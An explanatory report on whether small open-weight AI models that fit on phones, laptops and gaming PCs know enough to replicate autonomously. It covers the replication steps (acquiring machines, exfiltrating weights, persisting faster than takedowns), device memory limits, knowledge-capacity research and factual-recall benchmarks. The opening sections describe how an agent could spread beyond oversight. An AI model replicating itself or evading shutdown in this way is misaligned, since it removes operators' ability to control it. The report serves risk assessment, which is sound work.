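# Knowledge limits of small AI models, and whether looking things up could make up for them in autonomous replication

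## What is a small model, and why does its memory matter for autonomous replication?

Autonomous replication is the ability of an AI agent to obtain computing resources and set up working copies of itself without human help. Researchers treat it as a warning sign because nobody could stop such an agent by switching off a single machine. The strongest AI models run on data-centre hardware, where an operator can see what is running and shut it down. Phones, laptops and gaming PCs are far more numerous and less closely watched, but they have room only for small models, which store fewer facts than large ones. Would an agent that had to run on these devices know enough to keep itself running, and could it look up what it didn't know?

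### What an agent has to do to replicate

Definitions of replication differ mainly in how much they require. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on dangerous capabilities, counts a replica as complete when the agent has put its model weights, application code and runtime environment onto another machine without supervision. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also requires the system to spread across computing infrastructure and adapt to obstacles unaided. The difference is large, because a system could meet the first definition on one well-prepared machine and then fail permanently when a password expired.

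RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, splits autonomous replication into four parts. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to obtain machines or the money to rent them, exfiltrate its weights (move them to those machines), start the copy, and keep it running. Air and colleagues point out that the agent also has to move its prompts and the program that lets the model act, because without them the copy would have no instructions and no way to carry them out.

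Persisting differs from the rest because it never ends. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), which ranks self-sustaining agents by level, gives a simple condition for it:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

The left side is the rate at which the agent starts new copies, and the right side is the rate at which other people remove them. If owners and hosting companies shut down ten copies a day, the agent has to start more than ten a day. A single method of getting machines will not sustain that for long, because defenders learn something about how each copy got there when they remove it.

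### Parameters, tokens, context and harness

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, together with a little code that does arithmetic with them. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. The weights store the model's parametric knowledge, which is whatever it can recall without looking anything up. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the file for anyone to download.

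Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Instructions, documents and the record of what the agent has done so far all take up this space, and long tasks fill it. Air and colleagues ran into this problem with their open-weight models, so they split the work between two agents. The first gained access to the test server, then handed the copying to the second, which started with an empty window.

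On its own, a model only produces text. The agent harness is the program that turns that text into action by running the commands the model writes, passing back the results and keeping notes. A harness is small compared with the model's weights, but it changes what the same weights can do. Inkling 2 Mini, a small model that Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026, is one example. An adapter for one coding harness cut the tokens the model generated by 37 to 47% and its tool calls by 27 to 39%, with no significant change in accuracy, according to a review reported in *思維機器實驗室推開源模型 20GB容量支援地端運算* (葉, 2026).

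Retrieval means fetching text from a search engine or a document store and placing it in the context window. The model can use the text only while it stays there, and has to fetch it again if it needs it later. So an agent that looks things up to make up for a small parametric memory uses up limited space in its context window.

### How much memory the weights take

A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters times the bits used to store each one, divided by the eight bits in a byte. Developers commonly release models at 16 bits per parameter. Quantization stores each parameter less precisely, often at 4 bits, which shrinks the file to a quarter of its 16-bit size.

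| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB |
| 35 billion | 70 GB | 17.5 GB |

Real files are larger than the last column shows, because quantized formats also store scaling factors and usually keep some sensitive parts at higher precision. According to The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model*, a 27-billion-parameter model needs around 18 GB with standard compression, or a little over 5 bits per parameter. Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August 2026, should take 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter, but The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) puts it at under 20 GB, down from over 55 GB.

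Some developers go much further. PrismML, a company founded by Caltech researchers, took Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and reduced each parameter to two or three possible values. The resulting model, Bonsai 27B, comes in a 5.9 GB version (7 to 8.5 GB in the packages people can run) and a 3.9 GB version. The Decoder reports that in PrismML's own evaluation on 15 benchmarks, the larger version keeps 95% of the original's performance and the smaller one 90%.

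Whether a mixture-of-experts model fits on a machine depends on its total number of parameters. The model uses only some of them for each token, which makes it fast, but it normally has to keep them all in memory because the next token may need any of them. Kundu's *Google's Gemma 4 AI can run on smartphones, no Internet required* describes one such model in Google's open-weight Gemma 4 family, with 26 billion parameters in total and 3.8 billion active. It computes at roughly the speed of a 4-billion-parameter model but still takes at least 13 GB at 4 bits.

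A running model also needs memory for a cache of intermediate results for the tokens in its context window, and this cache grows with the text. A household computer may therefore run out of memory before the text reaches the model's advertised context length. Inkling 2 Mini accepts up to a million tokens, but its weights take about 20 GB, which on a 32 GB computer leaves at most 12 GB for the cache, the operating system and any other open programs.

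### What household machines can hold

Counterpoint Research's *Global Smartphone Average DRAM Hits Record 8.4GB in 2025* (2026) reports that the average phone sold in December 2025 had 8.4 GB of memory, up from 7.4 GB a year earlier. Phones at $600 and above averaged around 11 GB, and 12 GB is becoming standard at the high end. An app can use only part of this memory. PrismML says that an iPhone with 12 GB makes about 6 GB available to any one app, and the model and its cache have to share it. That is plenty for the two smallest Gemma 4 models, which have about 2 and 4 billion active parameters, and just enough for the 3.9 GB Bonsai.

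Laptops sold since 2024 have mostly come with 16 GB of memory, but rising memory prices led to cheaper models with less in 2026. Apple and Dell both released 8 GB machines. Engadget's *RAM prices are crazy high* (2026) reports that Dell's was already using 80% of its memory before any programs were opened. That leaves about 1.6 GB, less than a 4-billion-parameter model needs at 4 bits. Microsoft has since tuned Windows to keep up to 2 GB more active data in memory on such machines, according to TechRadar's *Bad news, budget fans* (2026), which also reports that Asus may move some entry-level and mid-range PCs from 16 GB back to 8 GB. By December, HP was selling a 4 GB laptop, according to Windows Central's *Is 2027 the year that 4GB laptops make a comeback?* (2026). MacTech's *Apple’s average smartphone DRAM reached almost 10GB in December 2025* (2026) reports that some entry-level phones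 are also returning to smaller memories.

A gaming PC has ordinary memory and faster memory on its graphics card. A model runs best when it fits entirely in the card's memory. In the September hardware survey of users of the game store Steam (Steam, 2026), 26.7% of users had 8 GB of graphics memory, 13.1% had 12 GB, 27.2% had 16 GB, and only 7.4% had 24 GB or more.

These shares are not very reliable. IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026) reports that two months later the 8 GB group was at 35.0%, the 16 GB group at 17.1% and the 24 GB group at 2.3%. The article attributes the shift to new graphics cards spreading quickly. But the 8 GB group grew by eight percentage points in one month while the most common card gained 0.12, so a change in who answered, or in how the software read their machines, seems more likely. HotHardware, commenting on an earlier edition, suspected that the 16 GB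 figure includes many computers without a separate graphics card, whose graphics chip borrows ordinary memory. Cards with 24 GB are rare in every version of the figures, even among people who play games on their PCs. Larger amounts of ordinary memory are more common, and in both months about four users in five had either 16 or 32 GB. A model can run wholly or partly from ordinary memory, but more slowly.

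| Machine | Room for a model | Small open-weight models of late 2026 that fit |
|---|---|---|
| High-end phone, 12 GB | about 6 GB | Gemma 4 Effective 2B and 4B; Bonsai 27B at 3.9 GB |
| Laptop, 8 GB | 1.6 GB or a little more | Gemma 4 Effective 2B at best |
| Laptop, 16 GB | several GB | Gemma 4 Effective 4B; the larger Bonsai 27B if little else is open |
| Mac, 32 GB | 20 GB or more | Inkling 2 Mini |
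| Gaming PC, 8 GB card | under 8 GB | Gemma 4 Effective 4B; Bonsai 27B at 3.9 GB |
| Gaming PC, 24 GB card | under 24 GB | Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer (30B) and Gemma 4 31B, all at about 4 bits |

The last row shows why 35 billion parameters is a sensible upper limit for "small". A model of that size takes 17.5 GB at 4 bits before overheads, which leaves little room on a 24 GB card. Published replication tests have not been limited to such cards. Air and colleagues ran their 27- and 35-billion-parameter models on a data-centre card with 80 GB, more than three times the memory of a good gaming card.

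### Recalling, following, adapting

"Knowing how" to rent a server covers at least three abilities, and a small memory may not impair them equally.

One is recalling a fact, such as which identity documents a hosting company asks for or what a software option is called. Such facts are arbitrary, so a model can't work them out by reasoning and must either have stored them or get them from outside. The number of parameters limits how much a model can store, which is why researchers express knowledge capacity in bits per parameter. A model that lacks a fact often confabulates, giving a fluent but false answer. An agent will notice some of these errors quickly, since an invented software option produces an error message within a second, but an invented rule about an account may go unnoticed until the company closes the account.

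Following a procedure requires less stored knowledge, because the steps can come from a document. The model then needs to read accurately, do things in order and keep track of where it is. A model that can do this with one installation guide can probably do it with many, without storing any of them. This is the main reason to expect size to matter less here, though compression gives some cause for doubt. In PrismML's tests of Bonsai, a compressed model, maths and coding ability barely declined. The bigger losses were in image understanding, following instructions and using tools, and an agent depends heavily on the last two. The figures are the vendor's own, and storing parameters coarsely is not the same as having fewer of them. Still, they are evidence against assuming that a model that has lost some facts will otherwise act as before.

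Another skill is adapting when the procedure fails, which means noticing that a step went wrong, working out why and finding another way. *Self-Sovereign Agent* places this skill at its fourth level. Agents at the third level can rent new machines, transfer their keys and memory, and resume work, but only agents at the fourth can also revise their strategies, tools and code, test the changes and watch for new faults. OpenAI's description of "model autonomy", quoted in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), also includes adapting to changes in the environment. The same paper notes that OpenAI chose to test necessary substeps instead of the whole task. Such tests are easier to score, but they can miss cases where a small mistake in one step ruins the next.

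Adapting draws on reasoning, and developers can improve reasoning without adding parameters. Inkling 2 Mini, for example, has 24 layers but passes each token through the middle 12 three times, so it does 48 layers' worth of processing with 24 layers' worth of storage. There is no obvious reason why the extra passes would let it store more facts. Thinking Machines claims that the model beats Qwen3.8-27B on coding tests at about a sixth of the cost per task (Faisal, 2026, *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*). Training also matters. Meta advertises "failure recovery" as a feature of Muse Glimmer (Engadget, *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*), and in the tests by Air and colleagues, a newer 27-billion-parameter model replicated more often than an older one with 122 billion. That comparison is less lopsided than it sounds, because the older model is a mixture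 of experts that uses only 10 billion parameters per token.

Adaptation still depends partly on memory. To recover from a failure, an agent has to recognise what kind of failure it is. It is also unlikely to search for an alternative, such as a different type of service, unless it suspects that one exists.

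## How much factual knowledge fits in a given number of parameters?

General-knowledge quizzes are a poor measure of how much a model's weights can hold. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) give the example of a Meta Llama model with 70 billion parameters that scores 63.6% on a test of world knowledge, and one with 7 billion that scores 48.9%. The larger model could have stored more than 1.3 times as much, since many of the questions may be about facts common enough for both to have learned. There is also no total to compare the scores with, because no one knows how much information the web contains. Researchers avoid these problems by training models on invented facts. They know exactly how much information those facts contain, and can calculate how much of it the weights stored.

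### Counting facts in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li treat each fact as a tuple of name, attribute and value, such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 2 October 1996). The size of a fact in bits depends on how many values the attribute could have had. One bit distinguishes between two equally likely options, so a birth city drawn from a list of 200 takes log₂ 200 bits, or about 7.6. The bit complexity of a set of tuples is the fewest bits needed to write them all down.

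Their main dataset consists of invented people, whose attributes a program picks at random from fixed lists:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Gender | 2 | 1.00 |

That makes 47.6 bits per person. There are 160 million possible names, so knowing which ones occur in a dataset of a million people adds log₂ 160, or 7.3 bits per person. The total for a million people is therefore about 55 million bits.

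The program then writes short biographies, choosing among 50 sentence patterns for each attribute and shuffling their order, so that the same facts keep returning in different words. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of the GPT-2 type on these biographies and nothing else. To find out what a model had stored, they used its loss, which is higher the less probability the model gives to the text that actually comes next. They counted the loss only on names and values, because predicting the words "was born in" takes no knowledge of the person. The capacity ratio, in bits per parameter, is

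$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left[(\log_2 N_0 - L_1) + (\log_2 S_0 - L_2)\right]$$

Here *N* is the number of people, *P* the number of parameters, *N*₀ the number of possible names and *S*₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes. *L*₁ is the average loss on a name and *L*₂ the average loss on all of one person's values, both in bits. If a model guesses the values at random, *L*₂ equals log₂ *S*₀ and the second bracket is zero. If it gives the right values with certainty, *L*₂ is zero and the model gets credit for all 47.6 bits. A model also gets credit for partial knowledge, so one that has narrowed a birth city down from 200 candidates to two gets 6.6 of the 7.6 bits.

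Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on datasets describing 10,000 to 10 million people. The best models at every scale stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. When the data held no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly all of it, so storing the facts about a million people takes about 30 million parameters. The number and width of the layers, the number of attributes and the length of the values had little effect on the number of bits stored per parameter. Even removing the feed-forward layers, where many researchers had thought models store facts, left it almost unchanged.

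A model might be able to complete a biography without being able to answer a question about the person. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model further on questions and answers about half of the people, then asked it about the other half. Accuracy held up well except in models at the limit of their capacity, where it fell by a factor of 1.2. This result depended on the biographies being worded in varied ways. In earlier work, they had found that when each person's biography always uses the same sentences, a model can recite it but answers almost no questions about it. A fact that appears on the web only as one much-copied line of documentation could therefore take up space in the weights and still be unavailable when an agent needs it.

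A later paper in the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), uses this test to compare model designs, and *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applies it to models that pass each token through the same layers several times.

### Exposures, experts and junk

The 2-bit figure is for facts that appeared 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li measured 1 bit per parameter. An exposure counts whatever its wording, so famous facts reach high counts quickly. They suggest that one pass through Wikipedia might present the capital of the United States 1,000 times, and one pass through Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, a million times. The payment rules of a minor hosting company will appear far less often.

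With 100 exposures, how much a model stores also depends on its design. GPT-2 stores about 1.3 times as much as Llama and Mistral models. Allen-Zhu and Li found that this is because Llama and Mistral use a type of feed-forward layer that learns more slowly. With 1,000 exposures, the difference disappears.

Quantizing a trained model from 16 bits to 8 caused no measurable loss of knowledge, even in models that already stored as much as they could. Quantizing to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

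Mixture-of-experts models can store more facts than ordinary models that use the same number of parameters per token. Allen-Zhu and Li built models with 32 experts that use only 8.8% of their parameters for each token. Their capacity per total parameter was lower than that of ordinary models by a factor of 1.3 with 1,000 exposures and 1.5 with 100. If the Gemma 4 model with 26 billion total and 3.8 billion active parameters behaves the same way, it can hold up to about 5 GB of facts. An ordinary model with 3.8 billion parameters could hold just under 1 GB.

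Junk text did the most damage. In this experiment, one eighth of the training text described the people whose facts counted. The other seven eighths described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that each of them appeared less than once on average. Allen-Zhu and Li express the losses relative to 100 exposures without junk, which in bits per parameter comes to roughly the following:

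| Exposures to each useful fact | No junk | 7/8 junk | 7/8 junk, useful text marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 300 | not given | 0.33 | 1 |
| 600 | not given | 0.67 | not given |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.77 | not given |

At 100 exposures the loss is twentyfold. The junk slows down the learning of everything else rather than filling up the weights, since the models learned almost nothing about people who rarely appeared in the data. More exposures recover much of the loss. Repetitive junk was harmless. When the junk seven eighths of the data described the same 1,000 people repeatedly, the models learned the useful facts as well as they would have without it.

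The last column of the table shows results for a simple remedy. Allen-Zhu and Li put one special token in front of every useful passage, much as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia article. The training text did not explain the token, but the models still learned the marked passages much faster. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore hold very different amounts of knowledge, depending on how their developers cleaned and labelled the training text.

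### Why random data gives 3.6 bits in one test and 0.8 in another

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, studied how much information of any kind a model can store, factual or not. This is hard to measure because a model can produce text it has never stored. For example, when asked for 2 to the power of 100, it may work out the answer. So they distinguish unintended memorization, which is information about the particular texts in the training set, from generalization, which is information about the process that produced those texts.

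Morris and colleagues measured memorization by compression. If a text can be written in fewer bits with the model's help than without it, the bits saved are the information that the model holds about that text. To rule out generalization, they trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so that there was no pattern to learn. Each token takes 11 bits, so a sequence takes 704. As they enlarged the dataset, the number of memorized bits rose and then levelled off, at around 3.6 bits per parameter for models of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Training at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits were not used for storage. They call their figure a lower bound, since training may not find the best possible weights.

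In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (May 2026), Song and Ye studied when models switch from memorizing arithmetic tables to learning the rule. They adapted the method and found 0.785 bits per parameter, but they measured capacity under training conditions suited to that question, so the result is not clearly a failure to replicate the earlier one.

Their examples consist of four random tokens followed by one random label, and their measure counts only the label, which is worth 6.8 bits. To give the right label, a model also has to tell thousands of random inputs apart, which the measure doesn't count. In the test by Morris and colleagues, the first few tokens are enough to identify a sequence, and the model's recall of each of the 60 or so tokens that follow is counted.

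The training also differed. Song and Ye used dropout, which switches off part of the network at random during training, and strong weight decay, which keeps pulling every weight towards zero. Both work against memorization. Their weight decay setting was at least 50 times as high as any Allen-Zhu and Li used for their main result. They also stopped after at most 5,000 passes through the data. At the settings Morris and colleagues report, a 7-million-parameter model would make about 57,000 passes through a dataset just big enough to fill it.

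Song and Ye's models had only 5,550 to 20,658 parameters by the paper's own formula. Their small size is probably not the main reason for the low figure, because the smallest models Morris and colleagues tested, at about 80,000 parameters, scored above that study's average.

| Test | What earns credit | Largest model | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Names and attribute values, but not the sentences around them | about 500 million | 2 |
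| Morris and colleagues | Every token of a random sequence | about 20 million | 3.6 |
| Song and Ye | One random label per example | about 21,000 | 0.8 |

The first figure is the most relevant to an agent, which needs to recall facts even when a question is worded in a new way. The 3.6-bit figure is better read as an upper limit on storage of any kind. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they recall, treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range.

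### The ceiling in gigabytes

Multiplying these ratios by a model's parameter count, much as one would to calculate its file size, gives a ceiling on how much factual knowledge it can hold. The ceilings here are for a phone-sized model of 4 billion parameters and a gaming-PC-sized one of 27 billion.

| Condition | Bits per parameter | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
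| 1,000 exposures, weights at 16 or 8 bits | 2 | 1 GB | 6.75 GB |
| 100 exposures, weights at 16 bits | 1 | 0.5 GB | 3.4 GB |
| 1,000 exposures, weights cut to 4 bits after training | 0.7 | 0.35 GB | 2.4 GB |

The lowest figure for the phone model, 0.35 GB, would still hold the attributes of 59 million invented people.

A smaller model at 8 bits per parameter may store more facts than a larger one at 4 bits that takes up the same space. In 13.5 GB, a computer can fit 27 billion parameters at 4 bits or 13.5 billion at 8 bits. By Allen-Zhu and Li's figures, the smaller model would hold up to 3.4 GB of facts and the larger one 2.4 GB. The larger one may still reason better.

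Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. This comparison is much less solid than the rest of their paper. They count 4.5 billion words in Wikipedia and estimate that the textbooks contain fewer than 16 billion. But they say only that they believe all this text holds fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would be less than 0.7 bits per word.

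Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) gave a far more pessimistic estimate in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*. They trained models on real facts, mostly from a table of 10 million companies, and defined capacity as the largest number of facts a model could be given and still reproduce 95% of them exactly. Capacity grew linearly with model size. It also grew with the number of passes through the data, but levelled off at about 1,000 passes. They calculated that memorizing all of Wikidata, a public database with about 15 billion facts, in 100 passes would take about 1,000 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary.

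Lu and colleagues estimate that memorizing all of Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters, or about 67 per fact. At that rate, a 4-billion-parameter model could memorize 60 million facts, or 0.4% of Wikidata, and a 27-billion-parameter model could memorize 2.7%. The largest model in the study had half a billion parameters, so the estimate for all of Wikidata extrapolates to a model about 2,000 times larger. The estimate disagrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's less than it seems to, because Wikidata has almost as many facts as the Wikipedia and textbooks in their estimate have words, and because Lu and colleagues give no credit for partly right answers.

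### Do newer quantization methods keep more at 4 bits?

The 0.7-bit figure comes from a single method, GPTQ, which rounds the weights of a finished model. Allen-Zhu and Li suspected that good 4-bit models would need quantization during training, so that the model learns with coarse weights from the start. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) tested this on the same kind of biographies. Its 25-million-parameter model stored 1.72 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights. The ternary weights in the last column can take only three values.

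| When the quantization happens | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Ternary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training, best of the methods tried | 1.71 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| During training, standard schedule | 1.59 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| During training, improved schedule | 1.68 | 1.23 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

Newer methods of rounding a finished model did not help. At 4-bit precision, AWQ kept 0.12 bits and NF4 kept 0.17. GPTQ kept 0.14, a fifth of what Allen-Zhu and Li had found with it, probably partly because Paudel and Sheshappanavar gave every model more facts than it could store, which left no spare capacity to absorb rounding errors. They did not test methods that learn their own set of values for the weights, which might do better.

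Quantization during training raises the figure to between 1.0 and 1.23 bits per parameter. If that held for larger models, the 4-bit ceiling would be 0.5 to 0.6 GB at 4 billion parameters and 3.4 to 4.2 GB at 27 billion. It may not hold, because on the standard schedule 4-bit models kept 89% of the 16-bit capacity at 2.5 million parameters but only 32% at 50 million, although the 32% comes from a single run. A 4-billion-parameter model is 80 times larger than the largest of these. The amount of knowledge in a 4-bit model depends heavily on how its developer made it, so for now the number of parameters alone isn't enough to estimate it.

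The ternary results are relevant to Bonsai 27B, whose weights take only two or three values. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that their larger ternary models first acquired knowledge and then lost most of it late in training. This loss barely showed up in standard measures. At 25 million parameters, the ternary model's general uncertainty about the next token was only 1.6 times that of the 16-bit version, while its knowledge capacity was 11 times smaller.

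Some of that loss may be an artefact of the scoring. The models never learned to predict the birth month, and the output weights for the twelve months grew out of control, while the other predictions did not change. The paper does not establish how much knowledge was lost. The improved schedule, which lowers the learning rate only at the very end of training, prevented the collapse, but ternary models still stored only about a quarter as much knowledge as 16-bit ones.

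Evidence also comes from a model trained on ordinary text, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B. Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026), in *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, converted it to ternary weights with a short period of retraining. The converted model kept 86 to 88% of the original's scores on two tests of common sense. To test for specialist knowledge, they trained a simple classifier to pick the right answers to exam questions from the model's internal state, which bypasses any trouble the model has in expressing an answer. The classifier was right 43.8% of the time with the original model and 26.2% with the converted one, compared with 25% for guessing.

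Malik and colleagues work for a company that develops such models, so they had little reason to exaggerate the damage. They accept that longer retraining might have recovered some of it. Bonsai is about 36 times larger and was made with its developer's own method, so the result may not apply to it. But the result shows how Bonsai could score 90 to 95% as high as the original model on benchmarks and still have lost a much larger share of its facts.

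### From invented people to the web

The ceiling is most reliable as an upper limit. In the biography tests, almost all of a model's parameters are available to store facts, and each fact appears a thousand times in training. A model trained on the web also has to learn grammar, programming and usually several languages. These take up parameters too, and the biography tests can't be used to estimate how many.

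Models are also trained on far more text than they can store. According to Morris and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, it can store 16 billion bits, or one bit for about every 940 training tokens. When Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with web text, their models memorized individual passages until they reached capacity. Models trained on more text than that memorized less of each passage and relied more on general patterns.

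However, bits don't convert neatly into a number of facts. The invented attributes are independent of one another, so they take as much space as possible to store. Real facts are often partly predictable. For example, a company based in France probably charges in euros. Lu and colleagues found that their models memorized related attributes of the same company more easily together than separately, and could even infer some facts that were missing from the training data. But a model that had learned who runs a company needed about as much extra space to store which company a given person runs as to store an unrelated fact. The same was true of facts that it could have calculated from others it had already stored.

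Which facts a model stores depends largely on how often it sees them. In the company data, models memorized almost nothing reliably in fewer than about 35 passes. When Lu and colleagues taught a model two sets of facts in turn, the second overwrote much of the first. A model therefore barely learns a fact that the web mentions only a handful of times, and then trains on trillions of other tokens that can overwrite it.

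Total capacity is therefore unlikely to be the main problem for an agent on a household computer. Ten million facts of 8 bits each, about the information in a person's birth city or employer, would take up 40 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter, or 1% of a phone-sized model. But they would fit that compactly only if someone had chosen them in advance and repeated each one about a thousand times in training. Developers of general-purpose models have no reason to do that for hosting companies' identity checks and payment rules, so how well a small model learns those depends on how often they appear on the web.

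## Which facts do released small models fail to recall?

Released models were trained on text from the web rather than lists of invented people, and asking them questions shows which facts they have retained.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tests factual recall on a large scale. Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, put 1,400 short factual questions to 201 models, none of which could look anything up. He left out questions that a model could answer by reasoning, to test memory alone.

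### Accuracy by obscurity

Bojie Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity using six models of increasing size. A question went into tier 3, for example, if a 32-billion-parameter model answered it correctly and a 7-billion-parameter one did not. Tier 7 holds the questions that none of the six answered correctly.

Tier 1 includes a question about the capital of Norway, and tier 2 includes one about the composer of the *Enigma Variations*. Tiers 3, 4 and 5 include questions about the founding years of Hunan Normal University, Lawrence Heritage State Park and the town of Eliot, Maine. Tier 7 includes a question about the country where Tadekho Hill is. In the three hardest tiers, 43% of the questions name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

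The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each tier. The Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek models reasoned before answering.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | 87 | 60 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 98 | 79 | 26 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 97 | 96 | 51 | 26 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9 | 98 | 95 | 68 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
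| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 97 | 94 | 48 | 24 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 | 99 | 97 | 84 | 49 | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 99 | 99 | 68 | 34 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5 35B (mixture of experts) | 35 | 99 | 97 | 90 | 55 | 21 | 5 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (mixture of experts) | 1,600 | 100 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 84 | 46 | 18 |

A model small enough to run on a phone can recall most common knowledge. The 4-billion-parameter model answers nearly everything in tier 1 and most of tier 2, but only a quarter of tier 3. Models that fit on a gaming PC do well on tier 3 and answer between a third and just over half of tier 4. In tier 5 they answer about a fifth at best, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is far too large for any household computer, answers 84%.

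Even the low scores in tiers 5 to 7 probably overstate what small models know. Gemma 3 270M, with about a hundredth of the parameters of Qwen3.5 27B, also scores 17% in tier 5. It gets only 30% in tier 1, so it is unlikely to know the founding years of small towns. Guessing can raise scores, partly because naming a researcher's field correctly earns half a point even without supporting detail.

Averaged over the seven tiers, accuracy rises with the logarithm of model size. Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, Bojie Li fitted the line

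$$A = 0.242 + 0.159\,\log_{10} N$$

where *A* is the average accuracy and *N* the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points. The line gives 34% for a 4-billion-parameter model, 47% for one with 27 billion and 75% for one with 1.6 trillion. Its R² is 0.91, which means that size accounts for 91% of the variation in the scores.

Individual models still fall far from the line. Qwen3.5 35B scores as well as the line predicts for a model with 84 billion parameters, while OLMo 3.1 32B scores only as well as it predicts for one with 12 billion. Estimates of a model's size from its score have a margin of error of about a factor of 3.2 in either direction. For an agent, choosing the right model of a given size could therefore matter as much as having several times the memory.

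Total parameters predict a mixture-of-experts model's score better than active parameters, the ones it uses for each token, as in the experiments with invented people. Total parameters explain 67% of the variation in these models' scores, compared with 41% for active parameters. Qwen3.5 35B uses 3 billion parameters per token but answers more questions than the 27-billion-parameter model, which uses all of its parameters for every token.

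### How far to trust the scores

The first version of the paper, from April 2026, attracted attention mainly for its estimates of the size of closed models. Two researchers who post as Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) and found two serious problems. The code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion.

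In his reply, Bojie Li wrote that his AI agent and a coding assistant had generated the paper, code and data in about four days, and that nobody had reviewed them before he posted them. His revised version scores wrong answers as zero instead of penalizing them, which eliminates the rounding problem, and it drops 89 questions. He is still the only author, and a coding agent again did the experiments and the writing.

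These problems weaken the size estimates more than the scores of small models. The estimates for closed models depend on extending the line beyond almost all the models used to fit it, whereas the sizes of the small models are public. Some of the pattern does come from the sorting method, since the tiers reflect what six particular models could answer. But accuracy also falls from tier to tier for Gemma, Llama and Mistral models, which were not used in the sorting.

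A more serious problem for small models is that declining to answer gets the same score as not knowing the answer. Llama 3 8B answered 12% of tier 5 questions correctly and 40% incorrectly. Its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 3% correctly and 3% incorrectly, and declined nearly all the rest. The newer model may be unable to recall some of the facts the older one could, or it may have learned to decline when it is unsure. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations, so a cautious model may be able to recall more than its score suggests.

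### Newer models reason better but recall about as much

Small models have improved quickly on most benchmarks. Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed a "Densing Law", according to which the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every three and a half months. If that held for facts, an agent's owner would only have to wait, because within a year a model that fits on a phone would know as much as today's gaming-PC models.

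Bojie Li tested this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. He fitted accuracy to size and release date together, to see whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. In his data, a tenfold increase in size is worth 0.149 in accuracy, so doubling the effective size every 3.5 months should add

$$0.149 \times \frac{\log_{10} 2}{3.5} \approx 0.0129$$

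a month, or 15 percentage points a year. The measured gain was 0.0013 a month, or 1.6 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033.

This rules out the Densing Law for this kind of question, but there may still have been some progress. A gain of 0.0013 a month is equivalent to making a model about 28% larger every year. The top of the confidence interval is equivalent to nearly doubling the model's size each year, while the Densing Law predicts an elevenfold increase each year.

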